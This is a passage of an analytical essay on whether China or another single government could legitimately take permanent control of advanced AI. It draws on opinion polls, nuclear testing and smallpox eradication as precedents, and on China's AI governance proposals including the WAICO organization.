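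Polls on AI would do little to help an American president claim that voters had consented to the plan. In 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats by 54 percent to 36. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports that in all 50 states, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will go too far. Voters who want stricter rules for AI at home haven't asked for one American company to control the technology everywhere, though a president might read their worry as a demand for bold action.

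The Chinese public is divided over whether China should decide for the world. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, some respondents wanted China to share leadership with others, some wanted it to dominate, and 11 percent wanted it to have no leadership role.

### Trust in China and the United States abroad

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, contains the most relevant survey results from people outside China. In the first half of 2025, respondents in 25 countries said how much they trusted various authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. The figures are medians, so each is the result for the middle country when the results are ranked.

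| Authority | Some or a lot of trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in China to regulate AI varied widely by country. Pew Research Center found that more people trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, while only 13 percent of Americans and 7 percent of Japanese trusted it. At least 60 percent of people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did at least half in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. Answers largely followed respondents' general opinion of the country they were rating. In Turkey, for instance, 55 percent of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21 percent of those with an unfavorable view.

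General opinion has since moved toward China. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. China had the higher rating in most of the countries and the United States in six. Across the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while China's rose from 32 to 46. The table gives some 2026 results, including how many people had confidence in each leader to do the right thing in world affairs.

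| Country | Favorable view of China | Favorable view of US | Confidence in Xi | Confidence in Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 90% | 15% | 83% | 12% |
| Nigeria | 78% | 63% | 62% | 65% |
| Kenya | 76% | 63% | 73% | 63% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 29% | 62% | 20% |
| Mexico | 59% | 40% | 35% | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 41% | 37% | 26% |
| Brazil | 46% | 47% | 22% | 30% |
| South Korea | 28% | 45% | 25% | 22% |
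| India | 23% | 45% | 25% | 39% |
| Japan | 11% | 50% | 7% | 25% |

The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the polling firm Nira Data and the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, also puts China ahead of the United States. It rates countries from −100 to +100 percent. The 2026 edition covered 98 countries and nearly 100,000 people (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*). Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump* (2026) reports that the United States scored −16 percent, down from +22 two years earlier, while Russia scored −11 and China +7. China had scored +14 in 2025 (ScienceBlog, 2025), so its rating fell in this index in the same year that it rose in Pew's. The two surveys cover different countries, and together they show America's decline in reputation more clearly than any improvement in China's.

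### Whether trust gives China standing where it is popular

A defender of the test case could give up on Japan and claim standing only where China is popular. Most people in Kenya and Pakistan have confidence in Xi. Schulman and colleagues also find that 64 percent of South Africans think China takes the interests of countries like theirs into account, compared with 42 percent for the United States. If China stopped a dangerous race among AI developers, perhaps these people would have reason to accept the act as done for them.

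Trust gives people a good reason to let someone decide for them, but they still have to give that person permission. A woman may trust her brother completely, and he still may not sell her house without asking her. Pew asked people whether China could regulate AI effectively, which is a question about competence. It didn't ask whether China should control AI in Kenya or be allowed to stop laboratories in other countries. Answering Pew's questions also gave Kenyans no influence over decisions in Beijing, so the all-affected principle would still count against the plan.

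The claim would also give rival leaders standing at the same time. In Nigeria, 62 percent of people have confidence in Xi and 65 percent in Trump, so if confidence were enough, each could stop the other's laboratories on Nigerians' behalf. The European Union would have a stronger claim than either in most countries, since more people trust it to regulate AI. In the median country, slightly more people trust their own government to do so than trust the EU. In Indonesia the figure is 74 percent, and Indonesians would lose their government's say over AI if China took permanent control of the technology.

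Part of China's popularity may depend on the view that it interferes less in other countries than the United States does. In the 17 middle-income countries where Pew asked, a median of 75 percent said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China. In Colombia the figures were 75 and 30 percent. Disabling laboratories around the world would be interference on a scale neither country has tried, so people who like China for leaving others alone would have reason to change their minds.

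Many people who trust China know little about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that only 12 percent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, and Kenya and India were the only countries in the survey where fewer than half had heard at least a little. Knowledge about China may be limited too. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reports that about seven in ten or more people in Nigeria, Ghana, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh believe that the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms. Some may be comparing China with their own government, but few can have been thinking of the UN's findings on Xinjiang.

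The people most directly affected trust China least. American and South Korean developers would be among those it stopped, and Pew Research Center reports that at least seven in ten people in both countries have an unfavorable view of China. Support from other countries can't make up for that, because a Pakistani can't consent on behalf of a Korean. China also isn't popular everywhere else. In India, 23 percent of people have a favorable view of it, and India has more people than Pakistan, Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Thailand combined.

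Opinion can also change much faster than anyone could reverse a monopoly on advanced AI. The share of Canadians with a favorable view of the United States fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2026. A president who had used the 2023 rating to justify taking permanent control of the technology would now be governing it against the wishes of many of the same people. China could lose its lead in public opinion just as quickly.

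High trust makes it easier for a government to get real consent. Kenya's government could openly agree to give China a role in governing AI, for instance through WAICO, and Kenyans could vote against the politicians who signed. Because 73 percent of Kenyans have confidence in Xi, a Chinese proposal might well succeed, so Beijing would have good reason to ask them first.

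## Past decisions that affected the whole world, by type of government

Atmospheric nuclear tests are better evidence than opinion polls of what people object to when a government affects them without asking, because polls show only which governments people like. Democracies and authoritarian states both carried out these tests, and fallout drifted over people who had no part in the decision. If outsiders cared mainly about who approved a test, they should have treated American and French tests quite differently from Soviet and Chinese ones. By contrast, most of the world willingly took part in smallpox eradication, which an authoritarian government had proposed.

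### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. President Eisenhower had approved the test series. The bomb released nearly 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what its designers had predicted. Fallout reached the people of Rongelap and Utirik, who suffered burns, nausea and hair loss. The military evacuated its own men before the islanders. Fallout also covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

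The Marshallese had no vote in American elections. The United States governed their islands as a UN trust territory, under an agreement that obliged it to protect their health and land. In April 1954 they sent the UN a petition with 111 signatures, asking it to stop the nuclear tests. They asked that, if the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world, the Americans at least move people out first, teach them safety measures and pay for lost land. They said they objected to the danger and to losing more of their islands, not to American rule, which they called "by far the most agreeable one in our memory".

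The State Department's *Marshallese Petition* contains a draft reply in which the American government "greatly regrets" the effects of its H-bomb tests in the Pacific. The UN's Trusteeship Council, which supervised trust territories, took up the petition in July. The National Library of New Zealand's *H-Bomb Tests in Pacific* reports that the Soviet Union asked for an order to halt the tests, calling them a breach of the trusteeship agreement. Gerig's *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Dependent Area Affairs*, an American record of the votes, shows that no other member supported the Soviet draft. India wanted to ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, but only Syria voted for the main paragraphs of its draft. The Council instead passed a Belgian, French and British text by nine votes to three. An American letter to the secretary of state described this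 as tacit approval of further tests.

The members mostly voted with their allies. India, a democracy, voted against the United States, while the authoritarian Nationalist government on Taiwan, which then held China's seat, voted with it.

The Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee's *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People's Petition to the United Nations* (1956) repeated the earlier petition's demand before the next series of nuclear tests, but the United States continued testing in the islands until 1958. It paid Japan $2 million without admitting liability. A tribunal later awarded the Marshallese more than $2 billion, most of which they have not received.

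### The fifty-megaton bomb

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, and in October Nikita Khrushchev announced plans to end the new series of tests with a 50-megaton bomb. The UN General Assembly responded with *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1961), which passed by 87 votes to 11, with Mali abstaining. It asked only that the Soviet government not explode the bomb in the atmosphere before the end of the month. Three days later the Soviet Union exploded it over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

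All eleven countries that voted against the appeal were under communist rule, but communist Yugoslavia voted for it, as did Saudi Arabia, Portugal and Spain, none of them democracies. The American delegate, Adlai Stevenson, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the Soviet Union had rejected the appeal and had no justification for the explosion. Spain's delegate told the committee that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret and could not be trusted to keep a new moratorium.

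Secrecy is one objection that depends partly on the form of government. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the bomb, had opposed the new tests in a private note to Khrushchev, who told him to leave politics to politicians. In the United States, the chemist Linus Pauling could campaign openly against testing, and he gathered signatures from thousands of scientists. He also sued to stop the Pacific tests, but American courts dismissed the case.

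Within six months of Stevenson's complaint, the United States had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In July 1962 it set off an explosion about 400 kilometers above the Pacific that damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The three governments agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and more than a hundred others joined the treaty.

### China's tests

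France and China both refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and went on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Because they also had some of the same critics, they offer the closest comparison between a democracy and an authoritarian state.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, on October 16, 1964, on the authority of Mao Zedong and a small group of leaders. Its government said it needed the bomb for defense and called the 1963 test ban treaty a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of three powers. Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* counts 47 Chinese tests up to 1996, 23 of them above ground. China's tests up to 1980 released about 23 megatons in total, less than half as much as a single Soviet bomb tested in October 1961.

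Instruments in Pennsylvania detected fallout from a 1976 Chinese nuclear test, according to Makhijani's *Chinese testing at Lop Nur* (2022). He cites an estimate that the average thyroid dose across China's population was 0.14 milligray, well below the dose from a year of natural radiation. People living near Lop Nur, many of them Uyghurs, probably received much more than the average, and they had no more say in the testing than people in Pennsylvania did.

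The neighbors' complaints were mainly about health and the spread of nuclear weapons:

- The Press' *China's Atom Test Deplored* (1964) quotes New Zealand's opposition leader, who called the first test a threat to the health of China's own people and expected it to set off more tests.
- In October 1970, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, Japan's Foreign Ministry urged China to stop atmospheric tests while officials in Tokyo warned of fallout.
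- UN General Assembly's *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermonuclear tests* (1972) passed by 105 votes to 4. China, by then a member, voted against it, while Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, both one-party states, voted in favor.

In another 1972 resolution, reproduced in UN Documents, a UN conference in Stockholm condemned nuclear tests, especially in the atmosphere, and called on any state planning one to give it up. The parties to the 1963 treaty also treated the two holdouts, France and China, alike. A British minister said in 1973 that neither was bound by the treaty and that Britain had urged both to join.

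China continued testing despite these protests. EBSCO's *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* describes a relatively muted international response to the explosion of October 16, 1980, although fallout drifted toward the American Pacific coast. The National Interest's *What Were the Human Costs of Chinese Nuclear Testing?* identifies that explosion as the last atmospheric test by any country. In 1986 the Chinese government announced that it would conduct no more atmospheric tests.

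### France before the International Court

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974. Charles de Gaulle and his two successors, all elected presidents, approved the tests. *Nuclear Disarmament Activism in Asia and the Pacific, 1971-1996* describes how New Zealanders sailed small boats into the test zone in 1972, while Australian unions refused to load French ships or carry French mail. Labour parties opposed to the tests won elections in both countries that year, and in May 1973 both governments took France to the International Court of Justice.

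In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) at the International Court of Justice, Australia claimed a right to be free from atmospheric tests "by any country". It also argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, because only Australia could decide whether to expose its people to the radiation. France replied that Australia's own scientific advisers had found no danger to health, and that no rule of law prohibited the tests.

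France also denied that the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June 1973 the judges voted 8 to 6 that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia until they had decided the case. France carried out two more series anyway, in the summers of 1973 and 1974, as the Court later recorded. France then announced that it would test only underground. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) held by 9 votes to 6 that this public promise was binding and left nothing to decide, so the Court never ruled on whether the tests had been legal. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to return to the Court, which rejected the attempt, as Andrew Kelly reported.

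Australia could sue France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests, whereas China had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. This was a real advantage for outsiders, but France ignored the Court's order to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, and in January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

### Whether the objectors had a double standard

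In *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros* (1974), the French judge, André Gros, accused Australia of hypocrisy because it had hosted British nuclear tests and helped to run them. In 1962, Australia's foreign minister had said that the United States "must be free" to test in the atmosphere if the security of the free world required it. The table compares these positions with those on other countries' tests.

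| Tests | Form of government | Response in Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1950s | Elected | Both governments supported them |
| Soviet Union, 1961 | Authoritarian | Both voted for the UN appeal against the 50-megaton bomb |
| United States, 1962 | Elected | Australia defended them |
| China, from 1964 | Authoritarian | Both governments opposed them |
| France, from 1966 | Elected | Both governments opposed them, and eventually sued |

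Gros thought that Australia approved of nuclear tests by allies who might protect it and condemned all others. That fits the table better than the idea that Australia objected to authoritarian governments, since it also condemned tests by France, a democracy. The form of government did have some influence, because leaders defended British and American tests as protection for the free world, although France was part of the free world too.

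The 1963 treaty also explains much of the change. According to Gros, New Zealand's prime minister said in 1968 that his main objection to French testing, as to China's bomb, was that it went against an international trend toward limiting such weapons. Australia had also agreed to the British tests on its territory, but it never agreed to French fallout. Consent is only a partly convincing explanation, though, because the Australian government hadn't asked the Aboriginal people whose land the British used, and the Pacific islanders who lived downwind of the American tests in 1962 had not agreed to them.

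By 1995 the objections to Chinese and French nuclear tests were almost identical. The Independent's *Pacific enraged by Chinese nuclear test* quotes Australia's prime minister, Paul Keating, as saying Australians were angry that "both China and France have decided to continue testing nuclear weapons".

### Smallpox

In the 1950s smallpox killed about two million people a year. In June 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating it worldwide by mass vaccination. He made the proposal to the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote on its policy. The Soviet Union had boycotted the WHO for most of the previous decade. It had its own interest in eradication, because it had eliminated smallpox at home but travelers kept bringing it back from neighboring countries. It offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The Assembly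 asked for a study, then adopted the goal in May 1959.

Little happened for several years. The United States preferred a campaign against malaria, and the WHO spent only about $100,000 a year on smallpox. In 1965 President Johnson promised American support for vaccination in West and Central Africa. The next year the Assembly approved an intensified global program, although the budget passed by only two votes. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, directed the program from Geneva. The United States supplied money, staff and equipment, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine.

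The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Neither superpower could probably have done this alone. The Soviet Union had the vaccine and the original plan, but it could not send vaccinators into India or Nigeria without those countries' permission.

The agreement of other governments improved the plan. National governments paid about two-thirds of the cost, and their health services found the cases. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor who was short of vaccine, vaccinated only the people around each new case. This stopped the outbreak, and the program widely adopted the method instead of relying on mass vaccination. Governments could also refuse to take part, and Ethiopia's health ministry, which gave priority to malaria, did not start a program until 1971. Every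 year the Assembly could question the program's managers or cut their budget, so the member states kept some control over what they had approved.

Still, not every country's government had consented. Nigeria was a British colony when the Assembly adopted the goal in 1959, and the People's Republic of China, which eliminated smallpox on its own, had no seat until 1972. Many of the governments that agreed were unelected. Individuals also did not always consent, even where their governments had. The historian Paul Greenough has described how vaccinators in India and Bangladesh in the 1970s sometimes broke into houses at night and vaccinated people by force.

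The Assembly's approval also covered only the eradication campaign. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, said after moving to the United States that the Soviet military had produced smallpox as a weapon and stored it by the ton. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The other governments had agreed to let Moscow help end the disease, but not to let it exploit their vulnerability afterwards.

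### What the two cases suggest about standing

Khrushchev's unelected Soviet government both proposed to eradicate smallpox and exploded a 50-megaton bomb. Other countries joined the eradication project but voted 87 to 11 against the bomb test. The United States imposed the Castle Bravo nuclear test on the Marshall Islands, and a decade later it paid for vaccination in African countries whose governments had agreed to it. The form of government explains little of this difference, since each superpower acted both with and without other countries' agreement.

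Consent may not explain all of it either. Vaccination saved lives and fallout endangered them, so people might have welcomed any government that did the first and condemned any that did the second. But the Australian case suggests that consent still mattered. Australia's scientific advisers had found no significant danger from the French tests, yet its government insisted on deciding what landed on its territory. Australia also alleged harm, but lawyers use every argument they have, and the unions and protesters who turned against France evidently did not think reassurance about the dose settled the matter. The forced vaccinations in South Asia also suggest that consent mattered, because people resisted something that would probably have done them good.

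The test case would combine features of both. Its supporters would compare it to smallpox eradication, a benefit to everyone that needs one organizer. Even if they were right about the benefit, the actor would have skipped putting its plan to other governments, a step that took Zhdanov less than a year. A leadership in Beijing or Washington that had a year to spare could not cite urgency as its reason for skipping that step.

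Great powers have repeatedly affected the whole world without permission, but other states never accepted the practice as law, and they protested against the nuclear tests for decades. This weakens any argument that precedent justifies the practice. Such an argument would also benefit the developers whom the actor wants to stop. Gros defended France by arguing that states are equal and that no country may dictate another's defense policy. If the tests established any right, it was each state's right to develop a dangerous technology at home, and a laboratory in London or Hangzhou could claim it too. China's 1964 complaint about a monopoly of three powers would apply even more strongly to a monopoly held by a single power.

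### Where the analogy fails

Fallout from nuclear tests spread widely, but its effects on most people were small and diminished once the tests stopped. Testing by France and the Soviet Union also did not stop other countries from building weapons, passing laws or negotiating. In the AI case, everyone outside the controlling country would lose a choice about a technology that might shape most of their economy and security. Smallpox eradication was meant to be permanent, but nearly every government wanted the disease gone, and no country had to give up a capability it wished to keep.

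In the closest historical parallel, American officials in 1963 and 1964 considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the Chinese program with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. We can't know how other countries would have reacted to an attack. But an elected government seriously considered stopping a rival by force, and it hesitated partly because of the risk of war. An actor with a sufficiently advanced AI system might not face that risk.

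Governments have also agreed to let only a few countries have a dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries may keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The bargain is unequal, and many governments complain that the five have not kept their promises. But each country decided for itself whether to join, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice.

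Treaties like these also depended on bargaining power. In 1963 Washington and Moscow could each offer to stop tests that the other wanted stopped. Australia could threaten France with lawsuits and boycotts. Once the actor in the test case had succeeded, other governments would have little to offer or withhold, so they could not count on negotiating a better arrangement later.

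## What China claims for itself on AI

China's government denounced the nuclear monopoly of three powers in 1964 and now warns against a monopoly on AI. Since 2023 it has published a series of proposals for governing AI. If these amounted to a claim to decide for humanity, the next question would be who had accepted that claim. If China claims less than that, its leaders can't use the proposals to justify the plan in the test case, and what they have said may count against them.

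### Four documents and a slogan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure program. Its central principle is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". In the same text the Chinese government opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", mainly a reference to American export controls on advanced chips. It also called for AI to remain under human control and supported talks at the UN on a new international institution.

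On July 1, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. It passed by consensus, with American support. Guangming Daily (2026), a Communist Party newspaper, counts more than 140 co-sponsors. No other Chinese proposal on AI has won such wide agreement. But the resolution isn't binding, and no government gave up any decision-making power by supporting it.

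*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which China released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". In September 2025 Xi presented the Global Governance Initiative, which covers international affairs in general. Its first principle is sovereign equality, which he explained as meaning that all countries, regardless of size, strength and wealth, should be equal participants and decision-makers in global governance. He also said that a few countries must not impose their house rules on everyone else.

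The slogan behind these claims is "a community with a shared future for mankind", which Xi has used since 2013. The National People's Congress added it to the constitution in March 2018, in the same amendments that abolished the presidential term limit. In a 2023 white paper, the government denied that the aim was to replace one system or civilization with another. Some foreign governments remain wary. In 2020 Britain, speaking also for the United States, India, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future" in a UN anniversary declaration because it sounded too much like the Party's slogan, and the drafters changed it.

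Xi opened the next Shanghai conference in person on July 17, 2026. He said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo effort, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists his promises for the next five years: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries.

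### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its government put forward in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) says the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works through "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". It exists to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards,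 making countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI, none of which involves limiting what anyone may build.

The ministry's summary doesn't describe WAICO's organs or voting rules, which would determine how much weight China has. If each member had one vote, China would have one of 38. If members decided by consensus, Lesotho could block a decision that China wanted. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend largely on capital. China holds about a quarter of them, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. But under any voting rule, a majority in WAICO could not bind Britain or South Korea, which haven't joined.

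The agreement takes effect for a country only after it confirms its signature. The National People's Congress Standing Committee, the legislature's permanent body, ratified it for China on November 6, 2026. Three days later, Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman saying that China was the first to ratify and that the number of founding members had reached 38. Later that month, according to the news agency Tatar-inform, Russia's government accepted the agreement and instructed its diplomats to notify China, which keeps the official record of members. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives November 26 as the date the agreement enters into force. Russia's decree also took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

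Beijing therefore went through more formal procedure to join a body that coordinates technical standards than it would need to approve the plan in the test case. The leadership published the decision to join, submitted it to the legislature's standing committee and explained it at a press conference. The committee doesn't defy the leadership, but foreign governments at least knew what China was proposing and could decline.

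### Who signed

The Russian news agency RIA Novosti named the original signatories: ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) gives the same African and Asian counts. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds eight countries that signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The table uses the UN's 2026 population projections for both lists.

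| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.41 billion | 17% |
| The other 28 original signatories | 1.60 billion | 19% |
| The eight that signed in late July | 0.34 billion | 4% |
| Everyone else, including the 38th founding member | 4.95 billion | 60% |

The original signatories govern about 36 percent of the world's population, or 38 percent if the "Congo" on RIA Novosti's list is the larger of the two countries with that name. In either case, China accounts for nearly half of their combined population.

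On a generous count, only eight of the 29 signatories are electoral democracies, where the government could lose power in an election. They have about 700 million people, less than a quarter of the signatories' total population. Between 2018 and 2024, voters removed the governing party or coalition in Brazil, Lesotho, Malaysia, Senegal and Zambia, and ended the ruling party's majority in South Africa. Indonesia and Kenya also hold competitive presidential elections, although critics worry about the state of democracy in both. The count leaves out Serbia, Pakistan and Mozambique, whose oppositions have good grounds for calling recent elections unfair.

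A government's signature may also be weak evidence of what its people want. Myanmar's military-backed government could sign in Shanghai even though it doesn't hold the country's UN seat.

Unlike the test case, though, WAICO gives people in countries like Kenya some influence through their elected government, which knew what it was joining. A later government can decide how to use its membership or press to change the rules. Nigeria is on neither list of signatories, so the schoolteacher in Lagos doesn't have even that influence.

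Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South". The political theorist Michael Saward calls such statements representative claims, in which someone offers to stand for a group and the group may accept or reject the offer. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, and fewer than a quarter of them are on the two lists. India, the group's most populous member, is on neither. The organization is only months old and more countries may join, but so far most of the Global South has not accepted the offer.

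WAICO's members have their own reasons for joining. Interfax quotes a Russian deputy prime minister who expects membership to help sell Russian technology abroad. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models and warned against a few nations monopolizing the benefits. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution. Markets, access and influence are good reasons for a government to join an organization, but joining for those reasons doesn't give China permission to decide on its behalf.

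### Guterres and the countries that stayed out

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. That endorsement was useful to China, but he went on to say that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, whereas the plan in the test case would put one country and one company in charge.

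WAICO also fits awkwardly with the earlier documents. In 2023 China supported talks on an institution within the UN framework, but China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. WAICO's supporters reply that the agreement treats the UN as the central forum. Meanwhile, the General Assembly has set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which members approved overwhelmingly over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

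According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference where WAICO began. Most of the countries left without signing. No European Union member appears on either list, and neither do Japan, South Korea or Britain. Governments seldom explain why they haven't signed, so their motives are partly guesswork. The EU has its own AI law and less need for Chinese standards. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense, and India has a disputed border with China and hosted its own AI summit in February 2026. La Verità presents the organization as a Chinese attempt to dictate the rules, and expresses concern that Europe lacks the chips and models to be independent of China or the United States.

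The American government's reason is the easiest to document. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before China's in July 2025, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Washington also promotes its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs without depending on China.

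### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Even a modest channel could reduce the danger behind the test case, because each government fears that the other's companies are careless and has few ways to check.

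China then tried to connect these talks to its own organization. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, used a People's Daily article to invite the United States to join WAICO. He wrote that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. In Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting on November 19, Xi called for coordination on AI and for keeping it under human control. Trump rejected "globalist regulation".

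Declining to join WAICO doesn't mean the United States opposes rules on AI. Washington had just agreed to a dialogue on the most dangerous systems, and in March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsored. It also has reasons to decline WAICO in particular, because a rival designed and hosts the organization and most of its members are authoritarian.

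People elsewhere have reason to welcome the dialogue because it makes an accidental conflict less likely. They also have reason to be nervous, because it is the kind of arrangement among a handful of countries that Guterres warned about. If Xi and Trump agreed that only their two countries could build advanced AI, they would be deciding for the four-fifths of humanity who live in neither.

### Convening and deciding

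In its AI proposals, the Chinese government claims to propose, host, train and pay, but never claims a right to decide for other countries. Guangming Daily contrasts China, which builds a stage, with unnamed countries that build walls. Anyone may host, as Norway did in 1993 when it held secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians. Norway needed nobody's permission, and hosting gave it no authority over either side.

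A convener can still have a lot of power. It can influence the agenda, the staff, the drafts and the guest list. Technical standards matter too, because a country that builds its hospitals and ministries around one set will find it expensive to switch. A sensible Kenyan official would want to know who writes the first draft of each standard and whether a Chinese company already sells products that meet it.

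The meaning of "consultation" is another reason for caution. In Backer's account of consultation inside China, the Party sets the agenda. If WAICO worked the same way, members could discuss everything except what mattered most to Beijing. There is little evidence so far of whether it does. Foreign governments are also in a stronger position than Chinese citizens, because they can stay out and the Party can't punish their diplomats for disagreeing.

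Zhao Tingyang's idea of "all under heaven", a world with no outsiders, could support a larger claim, but China's leadership hasn't adopted it as a basis for binding other states. Official documents instead rely on sovereign equality, which assumes separate countries that may each refuse.

### The test case by China's own principles

China's principles are specific enough to compare with the plan.

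| China's stated principle | Source | What the plan would do |
|---|---|---|
| All countries may develop and use AI on equal terms | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Leave one country able to develop the most advanced AI |
| No technological monopolies | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Create one |
| All countries are equal decision-makers | Global Governance Initiative, 2025 | Let seven Party leaders decide |
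| Extensive consultation | WAICO agreement, 2026 | Tell other governments afterwards, if at all |
| No solo effort by one country | Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | Rely on one company and one government |
| AI stays under human control | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Comply, if the system works as its makers expect |

The plan violates five of the six. The leadership could try to defend it with the sixth, arguing that a right to develop AI can't include a right to lose control of it and endanger everyone. That limit is reasonable, and the 2023 text calls for testing systems according to their level of risk. But that limit would justify stopping a dangerous project anywhere, including in Hangzhou. It wouldn't justify exempting the Chinese company or stopping a careful laboratory in London, and the documents don't make Beijing the judge of which projects are dangerous.

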